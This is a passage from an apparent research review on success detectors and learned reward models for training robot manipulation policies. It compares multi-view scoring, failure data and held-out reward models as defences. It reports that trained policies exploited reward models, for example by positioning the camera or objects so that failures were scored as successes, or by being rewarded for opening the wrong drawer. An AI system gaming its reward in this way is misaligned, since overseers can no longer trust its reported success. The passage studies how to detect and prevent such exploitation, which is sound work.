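Requiring several acceptances in a row would help a learned detector if its errors were independent. A detector that wrongly accepts 10% of images would wrongly accept five in a row only once in 100,000 times. But a hand that hides the object in one image probably hides it in the next, and a wrong drawer that is open stays open. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) warns that a real detector's errors may be highly correlated over time.

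Querying a detector repeatedly and accepting its first "yes" makes a false acceptance more likely. If the detector wrongly accepts 5% of the time, independently on each query, it has a 34% chance of doing so at least once in eight queries. This may be why more frequent queries lowered success in one of Zhang and colleagues' three benchmarks, from 31.4% with a query every 128 steps to 12.7% with one every 16. The frequency mattered less in the other two. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether requiring several acceptances in a row would help.

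**Extra views.** In Guan and colleagues' experiments, where a detector selected the training examples, a second camera improved training in most settings. Other studies have measured only the accuracy of the scores. *AnyviewMeter* (Tu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) adapted Robometer to take several camera views together, which reduced its error in estimating progress by 41% to 69% compared with averaging separate scores for each view. The paper did not report whether a policy could still exploit the combined score.

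Averaging scores from several cameras is a weak defence against exploitation. *RMTL* (2026) rewards a robot with the mean of six cameras' scores, which can differ widely for the same scene. If a policy finds a pose that raises one score from 0 to 1 and leaves the others at 0, the mean rises by 0.17. Using the lowest score would remove this incentive, but one blocked camera could then prevent a real success from being rewarded. A camera that the robot can move gives even less protection. Schroeder and colleagues found policies that learned to position the camera or objects so that the reward model scored the task as a success. Adding views does not help if the reward model correctly detects an open drawer but does not account for which drawer the instruction named.

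Developers can automate the testing of hand-written success checks against known failures. *RoMA* (2026), which generates simulated tasks, runs each new check on the starting state, on a completed goal and on examples of failure, such as an object that hasn't settled. Its developers revised 20.1% of the environments after such a test found a problem. A test set for a learned reward should contain only states that can occur, as in the audit by Song and colleagues. Luo and colleagues' check meets this condition because it uses the starting policy's attempts.

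Failures can also serve as training data. Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026), in *The Right Kind of Wrong*, adapted Robometer to labelled failures from four sources: a person guiding the arm, a robot policy's own attempts, videos of people, and simulation. They used each version to train a real robot on three tasks. Average success was 40% with the original Robometer and between 60% and 73% with the adapted versions. On a cup-stacking task, the original predicted about 50% progress before any cup moved, and training with it reduced success from 45% to 5%.

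More failures did not always help. Adapting the reward model with ten policy attempts per task improved it, but using twenty made it worse than no adaptation, possibly because training also lasted longer. Accuracy on recorded attempts correlated only weakly with success in training (.24 and .40 over 15 cases, neither statistically significant). The robot's reward also included a human success label, so these results don't show how the adapted models would perform as the only reward.

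*Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) created examples of failure by editing recordings of successes to show the wrong object, an empty grasp or a gripper that hadn't let go. Adding these examples to the reward model's training raised average success on three simulated tasks from 72.2% to 80.6%. Also giving the model the history of each attempt raised it to 86.8%. The paper does not report how often the trained robots handled the wrong object. On the drawer task, success and wrong-object failures rose together, so a higher success rate alone doesn't show that robots have stopped handling the wrong object.

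Luo and colleagues could count wrong-object failures because the simulator recorded how far each drawer had opened. The re-rendered reward depends on the same information. Neither the count nor the reward transfers directly to training on a real robot, but a policy trained in simulation can benefit from both before it moves to hardware.

For real robots, Wan and colleagues propose scoring the policy at each stage of training with several other reward models not used in training. If the training reward keeps rising but the other scores don't, the policy is probably exploiting the training reward. But Robometer and RoboReward both rewarded the wrong drawer, so similar models could share the same error. The robot's own sensors provide more independent evidence, but *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) warns that the signal its detector found in simulated joint and gripper readings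 is fragile. On hardware, the most reliable option is still to have a person watch a sample of the trials and record which object the robot moved.
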